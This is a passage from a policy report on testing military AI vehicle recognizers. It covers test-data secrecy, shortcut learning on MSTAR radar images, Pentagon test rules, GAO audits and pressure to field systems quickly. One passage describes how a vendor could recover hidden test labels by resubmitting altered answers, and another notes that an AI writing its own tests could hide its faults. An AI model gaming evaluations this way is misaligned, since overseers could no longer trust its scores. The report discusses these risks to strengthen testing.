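The army could then write a requirement for the crew as well as for the model, such as "soldiers in the last two hours of a night shift shall catch at least 70% of the recognizer's wrong labels within 60 seconds." If crews caught 54 of 72 planted errors, or 75%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 64% to 84%, and it would be wider if some crews were much better than others. Because that interval extends below 70%, the army would need to test more crews to show that it had met the requirement. Testing soldiers costs more than testing a model on stored images, so program managers will be tempted to rely on the model's score alone.

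## Keeping test data apart from development

Testing a recognizer on stored images is easy, but the score predicts how it will do on a real road only if the developers did not shape the model around those images. A model is overfitted when it does well on particular training or test data but not on new cases. The usual protection is held-out data, which testers keep from the developers and use only on a finished model. Every score the developers learn weakens that protection a little, even if they never see the images.

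### How a reused test leaks its answers

Suppose a vendor trains 50 candidate recognizers, each of which would label 80% of new images correctly in the long run, and scores them all on the same 200 images. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the top scorer will typically get about 86%. The vendor reports 86% in good faith, but the same recognizer would score about 80% on 200 new images.

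Nobody in this example looked at the answers, but some could be inferred from the scores. If the only labels were "armored" and "civilian," a dishonest vendor could recover every answer. The vendor submits one set of labels, then changes the label on a single image and submits again. The score rises by half a point if the new label is right and falls by half a point if it is wrong. After repeating this for each of the 200 images, the vendor knows all the answers from 201 submissions. An honest developer who keeps every change that raises the score collects the same information, but more slowly and mixed with real improvements.

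*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of testing *k* models on *n* images. If developers choose the models without looking at earlier scores, the gap between measured and true accuracy grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If they use each score to choose what to try next, the gap can grow as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 50 models to 5,000 raises the first gap by about half and can raise the second tenfold.

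The second figure is a worst case, and the 86% is also too high for most vendors, because it assumes that the candidates make independent errors. Candidates from one vendor usually share training images and much of their design, so they tend to make mistakes on the same images. If all 50 were identical, picking the best would add nothing. Mania and colleagues looked at 66 models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If the vendor's 50 candidates agreed that often, the best would typically score about 84%.

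### MSTAR

Even test images that nobody has reused can give misleading results if they share an accidental feature with the training images. This happened with MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced the set in the 1990s, using radar that combines echoes received along an aircraft's path into a picture.

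In the standard test, developers train on 3,671 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and equipment as the training vehicles. Models have scored about 99% on this test for years.

Most of the public radar images come from one location (Liu, Li and colleagues, *ATRNet-STAR*, 2025), and images of one vehicle type often share the same background (*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, 2023). A model can therefore learn to identify a vehicle by the ground around it. Researchers warned as early as 2004 that several recognition methods were scoring well by exploiting echoes from the ground, which radar engineers call clutter.

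Later experiments measured the effect. One team trained a network on the clutter alone, without the vehicle or its shadow, and it still classified more than 40% of the images correctly, when guessing would get 10%. Another team removed the clutter from the images given to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Removing the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%. The second experiment is harder to interpret because the altered images looked unlike anything in training, which alone could have lowered the classifier's accuracy.

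*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) avoided the problem by blacking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every 128 × 128 training and test image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, averaged over three runs.

He then tried the same controls on ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. The dataset covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of setting. The last column of the table shows the results when the network trained in two open settings and was tested in cities, factories and woodland.

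| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar places | ATRNet-STAR, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| The vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| The background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The networks could score high in familiar places from the vehicle alone, but they also used the background. The background misled them in new places, where hiding it raised accuracy by 8 points. Even with it hidden, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background was only part of the problem. Trees and buildings also block or distort the echoes from a vehicle.

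Training on more radar data did not stop the model from relying on the background. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better than Shaya's first network on whole MSTAR images, but scored 79.2% on the background alone. A buyer comparing the two models' headline scores would see no difference. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint. Its MSTAR result agrees with earlier work by several teams, but its results for the newer set still need to be replicated.

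### Other radars, angles and places

Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition models under changed conditions. When the models were trained on one radar band and tested on another, the best two still scored 88% to 89%, compared with 96% in the standard test. Scores were far lower when the test images came from a new place, with the best of the ten models at 33.6%. When training images were taken from 15 degrees above the horizon and test images from 60 degrees, the best score was 21.3%.

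Changing the band only weakly tests whether a model works on another radar, because the same kind of drone carried both antennas. The team collected some satellite images of the same vehicles for a future version. Until someone reports a comparison with those images, the army should not assume that a recognizer trained on one company's radar will work on another's.

Gaps in the training images can also produce wrong answers that look convincing. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types but left 10 of them without images from the angle used in the test. When the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away, the networks recognized only 9% of images of the missing types and labeled almost 90% of them as one of the other 30. They did better, at 22.4%, when no type had images from the test angle. If the army photographs its own trucks from every height but an enemy launcher only from low down,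 a high-flying drone may well report the launcher as a truck. Ordinary code could reduce this risk by withholding the label whenever a likely candidate has no training images from near the drone's angle.

A weapon tuned to one test range has a similar weakness. The Mark 14's magnetic exploder was tested in the steep magnetic field at Newport, and the American missile defense program gave its kill vehicle the balloon's expected brightness in advance. In both cases, an engineer could work out what would change elsewhere, for example by looking up the magnetic field near the equator. But nobody chose to make the networks trained on MSTAR rely on grass, and researchers had to hide the vehicles in the images to discover that they did. The parallel is limited because MSTAR is a research collection, and military programs may have better images that outsiders cannot examine.

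### The evidence from civilian tests

Civilian researchers have checked whether years of reuse ruin a test, and found less damage than is theoretically possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, by taking images from the original sources and following the original selection steps. Developers had been tuning models on both collections for almost ten years.

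Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If reuse of the test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points, while an older type of model that had scored 85.6% on the original test lost 12.5.

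Most of the ImageNet drop came from the way the researchers built the new test. They had tried to match its difficulty to the old one by asking people whether each picture showed what its label claimed, but with only about ten answers per picture, some ambiguous pictures scored high by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to looking for rigged coins that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will also land heads every time and pass as rigged. When 40 people judged each picture, the new test proved slightly harder than the old one. After correcting for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

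This is good evidence that honest reuse does limited harm to a large test. But the ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and the army may have a few hundred. The table shows how far the best score will exceed 80%, on average, if every model has a true accuracy of 80% and the models make errors independently.

| Models scored | 200 images | 2,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
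| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |

The new civilian images also came from the same sources as the old ones, so these studies could not show what happens in a new place. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the rankings changed a good deal in new places, where the model that had come first in familiar ones came fifth and the one that had been fifth came first. The army can therefore probably still use an overused test to identify the best vendor for familiar conditions, but the result is poor evidence that this vendor meets the 90% requirement or would also win somewhere else.

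### Four data sets, one of them secret

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 on testing AI divides a program's data into four sets.

| Data set | Its use | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Comparing versions and tuning settings | Yes |
| Test | Checking the finished model | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | No |

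The data sets' names are easy to confuse, so a vendor that reports 93% "on the test set" may be reporting a score on images its own developers hold. The manual is also ambiguous when it tells testers to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing, which presumably means the fourth set. The army's contract should use that set's full name and require the vendor to name the data set behind every reported score.

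The manual also requires that the independent set have no "common instance" with the other three. Read narrowly, that rule is too weak, because two photographs of one truck taken a second apart are different instances. If the drone photographs each truck ten times and a random fifth of all the images goes into the test set, about 89% of the trucks will appear in both training and test. A recognizer could score well on the test by memorizing particular trucks.

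The army should therefore split its data by vehicle, site and date. If it has filmed at five sites, it can give the developers the data from four and hold back all the data from the fifth. The fifth is still only one new place, and the recognizer may do much better or worse at another. Developers can learn more from the other four by training on three, testing on the fourth and repeating this until each has served as the test. The best images for the final test are those that testers collect after the vendor has delivered the frozen model, because nobody could have trained on them.

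### Who keeps the data and how often they use it

Under the manual, the program manager must work with the test organizations to set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The trusted agent needs protection from the program office, which may want the system to pass. The independent tester should therefore hold the images and run the vendor's model on a government computer, using access secured in the contract. The vendor should receive a score and a general description of the failures, such as "misses wheeled carriers seen from behind," but not the images.

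Developers sometimes need to see a failure to fix it. Once testers release an image to them, the testers should move it to the regression set that developers use every month and add a new image to the held-out test. Without a separate regression set, developers who retrain a recognizer monthly would run 12 versions a year through the held-out test, even if nobody was trying to beat it.

The manual sets no limit on how often a program may score its model on the independent set. A limit of three versions per set would be reasonable for the army, since with 2,000 images it keeps the likely inflation of the score below one percentage point. The custodian can allow more versions by reporting a score only when it beats the previous best, an approach that Mania and colleagues trace to earlier theoretical work. Limits matter more when the pass mark is strict. A recognizer that mislabels exactly 1%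 of civilian vehicles has about a 5% chance of labeling 299 of them without an error. If three such versions are tested and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%.

Refreshing the test set with new images restores its secrecy. According to the manual, the independent set will grow more comprehensive over time, and planners should define that growth in advance. But new images make scores hard to compare, as the ImageNet replication showed. If version 7 scored 91% on the old set and version 8 scores 88% on the new one, the model may be worse or the images may be harder. Testers should run both versions on the new set before concluding that the model got worse.

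### Simulated images

The manual allows simulated images in the independent set if the test plan identifies which images are real. Simulation is attractive because real images are hard to get. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes how a French team that includes defense ministry researchers produced 21,600 simulated radar images in less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The team used vehicle models from the internet, without adjusting them to match the real vehicles in MSTAR.

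Recognizers trained only on these images scored 86% on real MSTAR images. That is lower than the usual 99% but arguably more informative, because a model that never saw MSTAR's grass can't have learned which patch of grass goes with which vehicle. Adding 30 variations of the ground to each image raised the score to 87%, while ignoring such variation could lower the score by more than 4 points.

Test scores can also overstate how well training on simulated images works. An earlier group trained a model on simulated images from a different public dataset and scored almost 95% on that dataset's real images. But the dataset's makers had used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulated images match. Camus and colleagues report that the score fell to 66% in a slightly less favorable test. An enemy will not supply such details about its vehicles, so the lower figure is probably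 the better guide to performance in the field.

These studies trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, which is safer than the reverse. If the vendor and the testers use the same simulator, the recognizer may learn the simulator's quirks and score well on test images that share them. Testers should at least use a different simulator and report results on simulated and real images separately. Suppose the recognizer scores 95% on 1,800 simulated images and 80% on 200 real ones. The combined score of 93.5% would hide its weaker performance on real images.

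### Scarcity and secrecy

These rules leave less data for development, and data are already scarce. A vehicle's radar image changes with the viewing angle, the ground, the position of its turret and even whether it carries spare fuel tanks. Eight people spent six months collecting ATRNet-STAR's images, and 14 labelers and two inspectors then worked on them for about four months. More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the cost and sensitivity of collecting other data. The army can't rent an enemy's newest tank the way it can rent trucks, and if it has captured only one, that tank will probably appear in both the training and test data.

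Classification helps the custodian keep test images from vendors whose staff lack clearance, but it also leaves fewer people to label and check the images, and stops one program from using another's. The Pentagon could keep a shared store of held-out images for several programs, so that those of each new site or captured vehicle could be used in more than one test. But a shared store would attract more submissions, and an enemy who stole it would learn what the tests cover.

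The army would still be under pressure to reuse test data. If it can log 2,000 civilian vehicles and each test of the 1% limit uses 299, it has enough for six fresh tests. With one new version a month, those tests would last six months if each were used for one version. Using each for three versions would extend that to 18 months but lead to more undeserved passes. When the fresh vehicles run out, the army will probably keep using the old ones, since the alternative is not testing at all. Its reports should then state how many versions have already been tested on each set, so that readers can judge how much of the latest result may be luck.

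## Checking current guidance against past failures

A program office that keeps reusing its test images, skips a winter trial or tests without a jammer may be breaking a rule, ignoring advice or doing nothing wrong, depending on which document applies to its weapon. A rule helps only if it addresses the cause of the failure, covers the weapon and binds the people running the program, and even then they may not follow it.

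### Law, orders and advice

Title 10 is the hardest of the American texts to change, since only Congress can amend it. It requires operational testing under realistic conditions before a major weapon enters full production, whether or not the weapon contains a learned model. Its section on operational testing does not mention training data or retraining.

The Pentagon's directives, instructions and manuals also bind the military services, but officials can amend them or grant exceptions without congressional approval. The main one for learned models is the Department of Defense manual of December 2024. It covers weapons the department buys by any route, including missile defense and classified programs. It does not apply to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) or reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards).

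Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. It requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and new testing if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from the review. If the army's drone passed its labels to a gun battery, the exemption would probably apply as long as a soldier approved each target, even if that soldier had 80 alerts an hour to check.

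Memos and guidebooks have less force. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 is advice for government teams running developmental tests, so a program that ignored it would break no rule, and revisions are expected. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", the department's name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, pointed out that it was a memo and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added that people building military AI understood the tenets to be important.

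Outsiders can find it hard to tell which texts still apply. In its review, GAO treats the 2021 memo and a 2022 plan for carrying it out as current, and DAU's change log lists the 2024 instruction that the test manual relies on. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy directed the department's AI office to align existing AI policy with it. A program office should therefore check the department's website for a newer version of the manual or the autonomy directive before writing a test plan.

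Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is a directive that defense staff must follow, but it governs the development and use of AI as a whole and is not a test manual. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), by the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI, describes how the policy is being put into practice. Their account is useful, but an outside audit would be more convincing, because reports on Ajax became more hopeful as they moved up the ministry.

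### Ten projects under audit

In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, audited how the Pentagon carries out its responsible AI policy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to a blog summary of the audit, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), these were the five military services under the Pentagon, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

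The Pentagon projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news account, lists several, including one to help the Army's planned XM30 combat vehicle detect drones and another to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Marine Corps was testing AI agents to help battalions make decisions when cut off from their commanders.

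The officials answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and EconoTimes reports these results:

- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four had not.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.
- Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets.
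- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

All ten projects had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. KJZZ adds that some were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps. A team with a laboratory prototype has less reason to have decided how it will monitor the finished system.

Ten answers are enough to show that a problem exists, because at least three officials close to a military AI project could not tell an auditor whether anyone would keep checking its outputs.

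The survey can't show how common the problem is. It covered less than 3% of the 378 AI projects the department had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from 12% to 74% of all projects. GAO did not draw them at random, so even that range doesn't apply. The problem would be more common than the survey suggests if the components tended to offer projects they were comfortable discussing, and less common if they offered unusually difficult ones.

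The answers also give little information about testing. An office can have an oversight board, a monitoring plan and requirements that match the tenets, and still test its recognizer only in summer. To tell whether the four officials who had identified no operational risks had looked carefully for them, GAO would need their test plans and results. The survey closed about five months before the January 2026 strategy, so its answers can't show what the strategy changed.

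### The causes and the rules

The table compares the main current American rules with the recurring causes of test failure. It also includes leaked test data, a problem specific to learned models.

| Cause | Current rule | Whom it binds | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing overlaps with production or updates | Test report before full production; new tests as the model changes | Law binds major programs; the manual binds programs within its scope | F-35 output stayed high for years without the report; three of ten AI officials unsure about monitoring |
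| Pressure to pass | Independent testers and reports | Law binds major programs, but a bad report can't stop a purchase | Independent reports continue, but the test office has far fewer staff |
| Unrealistic conditions | Realistic trials; test data that represent operations | Law and manual | Hard to check since the annual reports came down |
| No enemy countermeasures | Attacks on the model and its data | Manual, under survivability and lethality testing | Test ranges lack jammers, and skilled red teams are scarce |
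| Untested links | Testing of the model with the rest of the system | Manual | No count of AI programs that comply |
| Untested operators | Measures of users' understanding, reactions and workload | Manual, without pass marks | Navy policy does not ensure that fleet users help plan tests |
| Test data reach developers | A separate set that testers withhold | Manual, without a limit on reuse | No count of AI programs that comply |

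Current guidance has rules for most of the old causes, and several of these rules are good. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller computer. A program's test strategy must cover each model in a chain and the chain's combined results. Plans must also specify when and how often developers will retrain a model, including during the test itself, and how testers will repeat earlier checks.

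Under the Pentagon manual, program managers must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organizations are to help write contracts that secure the trained parameters. But the manual doesn't bind vendors, so access depends on their contracts. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, in answer to a GAO survey, said its industry partners' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms.

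Some of the gaps depend on whether the guidance uses *must* or *may*. Survivability and lethality testing *must* include evasion, poisoning and attempts to extract information from the model. Testing of the model alone *may* include tracking how it performs under attack. A program office could argue that a small unarmed drone needs little survivability or lethality testing, and then treat testing against countermeasures as optional. The army should close that gap in its own test plan by listing the attacks the recognizer will face.

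Current guidance does the least to address the pressure to pass. The manual requires independent data and a trusted agent to look after it, which makes cheating harder, but no testing rule changes the budget cycle, in which an early bad result hurts a program. The manual also doesn't require anyone to report how many versions of a model a program scored before one passed. The army could add that rule itself at almost no cost.

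Enforcement depends on the size of the program. The Pentagon test office approves exceptions to the manual for weapons on its oversight list, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief enforces the manual for the few programs he or she personally approves. For all other programs, the services apply it through their own acquisition executives, program managers and test agencies. If the army's drone is too small for the list, the army will judge its own compliance. The recent shortening of the list therefore moved some programs from outside enforcement to enforcement by their own service.

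Programs don't always follow even well-established software rules. *GAO Calls On Agile DOD Software Developers to Comply With Required Metrics* (Petersen, 2024) reports that GAO assessed ten Pentagon business software programs in 2024 and found that four had not used required metrics and management tools. Business systems are not weapons, and the sample is again small, but there is no reason to assume that programs follow newer and harder rules any better.

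### Models the manual leaves out

The manual covers the vehicle recognizer because its developers trained it on labeled images, the kind of learning the manual treats as most mature. If the vendor then added a second model to steer the drone around obstacles, and trained it on a million simulated flights with a reward for each safe arrival, the manual would not cover that model. A crash in service could start in either model or in the exchange between them, but the AI-specific rules would apply only to the recognizer.

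Replacing the recognizer with a commercial model that reads both text and images would also put the system outside the guidance's scope, even though misleading signs can fool this kind of model. Some of the projects GAO examined may fall outside it too. AiF describes a Cyber Command system built around a large language model, which is a form of generative AI.

Despite the exclusion, these systems must still undergo operational testing under the 2024 instruction on testing, and under Title 10 if the program is large enough. But no binding procedure covers the problems specific to them, such as deciding what counts as a correct answer when a model can word a recommendation in thousands of ways. The guidebook defers generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The department has worked on a separate toolkit for generative AI, but testers are not required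 to use it.

The department is fielding language models that the manual excludes, so a short interim rule would be better than none. It could require a frozen version of the model, withheld test cases, trials with ordinary users and a log of every failure, none of which depends on how the model works. The exclusion has a fair defense, because a bad rule could do harm if it required tests that measure the wrong thing and officials then took a pass as proof of safety. The manual's writers promised to add these models when the methods mature.

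When an AI tool writes ordinary code, the finished program may contain no model, in which case standard software testing applies. But if the same tool also writes the tests, it could misread a requirement and produce both a fault and a test that misses it, just as Newport's depth recorder failed to reveal the error in the Mark 14. Someone else should write the acceptance tests.

### The January 2026 strategy

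Hegseth's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, calls for an "AI-first" force and sets new development timelines. One target is to give users the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and allows officials to waive requirements not set by statute.

In a month, testers can run thousands of stored images overnight, try the model with soldiers for a week and stage a short red-team trial, but they can't collect the evidence the army wants about its 1% limit. If the army uses a new commercial model to label vehicles, and testers can log 20 civilian vehicles a day from the moment of release, they will have 600 after 30 days. That is enough to show that the model meets the limit in two of the army's 24 combinations of light, season and terrain, provided it makes no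 errors. Covering all 24 would take about a year. A model released in July would also reach units before testers could try it in real snow, unless the army flew it somewhere cold.

The army could still meet the deadline by releasing the model for the two conditions it had tested and adding other conditions as evidence arrived. That would follow the strategy and satisfy the testers, provided units kept the older recognizer for winter.

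The waiver power matters more than the deadline. It can't remove the operational testing that Title 10 requires, but the rules for learned models come mainly from the department's own documents, so they are the easiest to waive. These rules include testing on withheld data, testing against attacks on the model, and planning how to monitor it after fielding. A waiver may sometimes be sensible, such as when an enemy's new camouflage defeats every recognition model at the front and a commander accepts a retrained one after two days of checks.

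The waiver should state which test officials skipped, why they skipped it, and the deadline for running it. The units receiving the model should get a copy. The army can also write its most important test rights into the vendor's contract, since a waiver of Pentagon policy would not by itself release the vendor from a promise to hand over its training logs.

The strategy also makes model "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI, according to GAO. Testers cannot score objectivity until someone decides which questions to ask and which replies count as biased. For a vehicle recognizer, error rates by vehicle type would be a more useful measure.

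### Missing staff, money and authority

Even complete guidance can fail if there are too few people to apply it. The test manual makes the Pentagon's AI office responsible for issuing guidance on testable requirements and test methods for AI. By February 2026, that office's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to add staff during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026.

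A working council meant to help the services solve such problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the AI office said the responsible AI division had not organized meetings because of other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Officials from four of the ten components told GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The council has met again since, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by October 22.

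The department also doesn't know how many AI specialists it has. An earlier GAO review recommended that it assign someone to define and identify its AI workforce and set a timeline for the work. That recommendation remains open, as does one to clarify which organizations handle which AI duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Without a count, the department can't tell whether its test agencies have enough people who understand training data, or whether other offices could lend them some.

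Money is a separate constraint. *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Navy has no plan to replace the aging uncrewed ship it uses to test ships' defenses against missiles. If that ship is lost, the Navy will still be required to run realistic tests but will have no way to do so. Policy rather than money is the obstacle to another improvement, since the Navy rejected GAO's advice to ensure that fleet representatives help plan tests.

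Since August 2025, the head of the AI office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense. The under secretary also judges whether the developmental test strategies of major programs are adequate. Having adoption and early testing under one official may speed up both, but the same person now has to press for faster fielding and object to weak test plans. The Pentagon test office remains separate, which makes its loss of staff more serious.

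These problems need different remedies. Rewriting the manual would help with language models, but it would not replace the Navy's test ship or fill seven empty posts. Hiring would not stop a program office from waiving an inconvenient test.

### Whether the rules are too slow

Hegseth argued in a January speech that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles take months or years, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." He seems to have used "alignment" to mean how closely an AI system does what its users intend. On this view, a careful test program is dangerous if an enemy fields a working weapon first.

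The war in Ukraine supports part of this. Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy there within months. A guidance update that spent six months in testing would have arrived after much of that decline, and testers would have used outdated versions of the Russian jammers. Fixed annual trials are too infrequent when the enemy adapts every few weeks.

The auditors agree that the Navy has been slow to field drones, but they give other reasons for the delay. According to Jamison (2026), in *GAO Urges Navy to Accelerate Robotic, Autonomous Systems Development*, GAO found that changes of leadership and priorities had hindered a consistent approach, and that drone programs had to compete for money with the ships and aircraft the system was designed around. Loosening test rules would not fix these problems. The case for waivers would be stronger if officials published how many days each test rule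 adds and compared them with the days lost to funding disputes.

Critics think agencies are adopting AI faster than they can check it. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on September 21, 2026, that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put acceleration ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. He argued that people can exercise real judgment over a weapon only if they have learned from testing and training where it stops working. Patriot crews had approval authority in 2003 but lacked that knowledge.

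The department's policy is closer to Daniels than to Hegseth's speech. Its 2022 plan justified responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because troops who trust a system will use it sooner. That argument depends on the system deserving the trust. Soldiers who quickly accept a recognizer and then find that it misses tanks in snow may distrust the next version too.

Hegseth is right that the old pace of testing is too slow for software that changes monthly. The manual already requires testing to keep up with the model and calls for as much automation as possible. Keeping up takes people who can build automated tests, custodians for the withheld data, and units that can spare soldiers for a short trial every few weeks. The department has asked for faster testing while cutting the offices that would do much of it, so until it restores some of that capacity, officials who want speed will find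 it easier to get waivers than to run tests.

### A new command without a tester

The next organization to face this choice will be Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for its first operational capability. Planners want authority to buy equipment and act in some ways like a military service. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

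The milestones Vincent describes cover the commander's nomination, career fields for robotics and talks with Congress, but not testing. If the command buys drones for all the services, it could use one of their operational test agencies, create its own or rely on the companies' demonstrations.

The command has a chance to fix problems that no single service could. It could pay for one shared set of withheld images, a standing red team, and trials that connect drones from several manufacturers, including boats like those that collided off California. But a headquarters under orders to be ready in ten months will have strong reasons to postpone this work. Before the first contract, Congress could make the command's buying authority conditional on a named operational test agency that reports outside the command.
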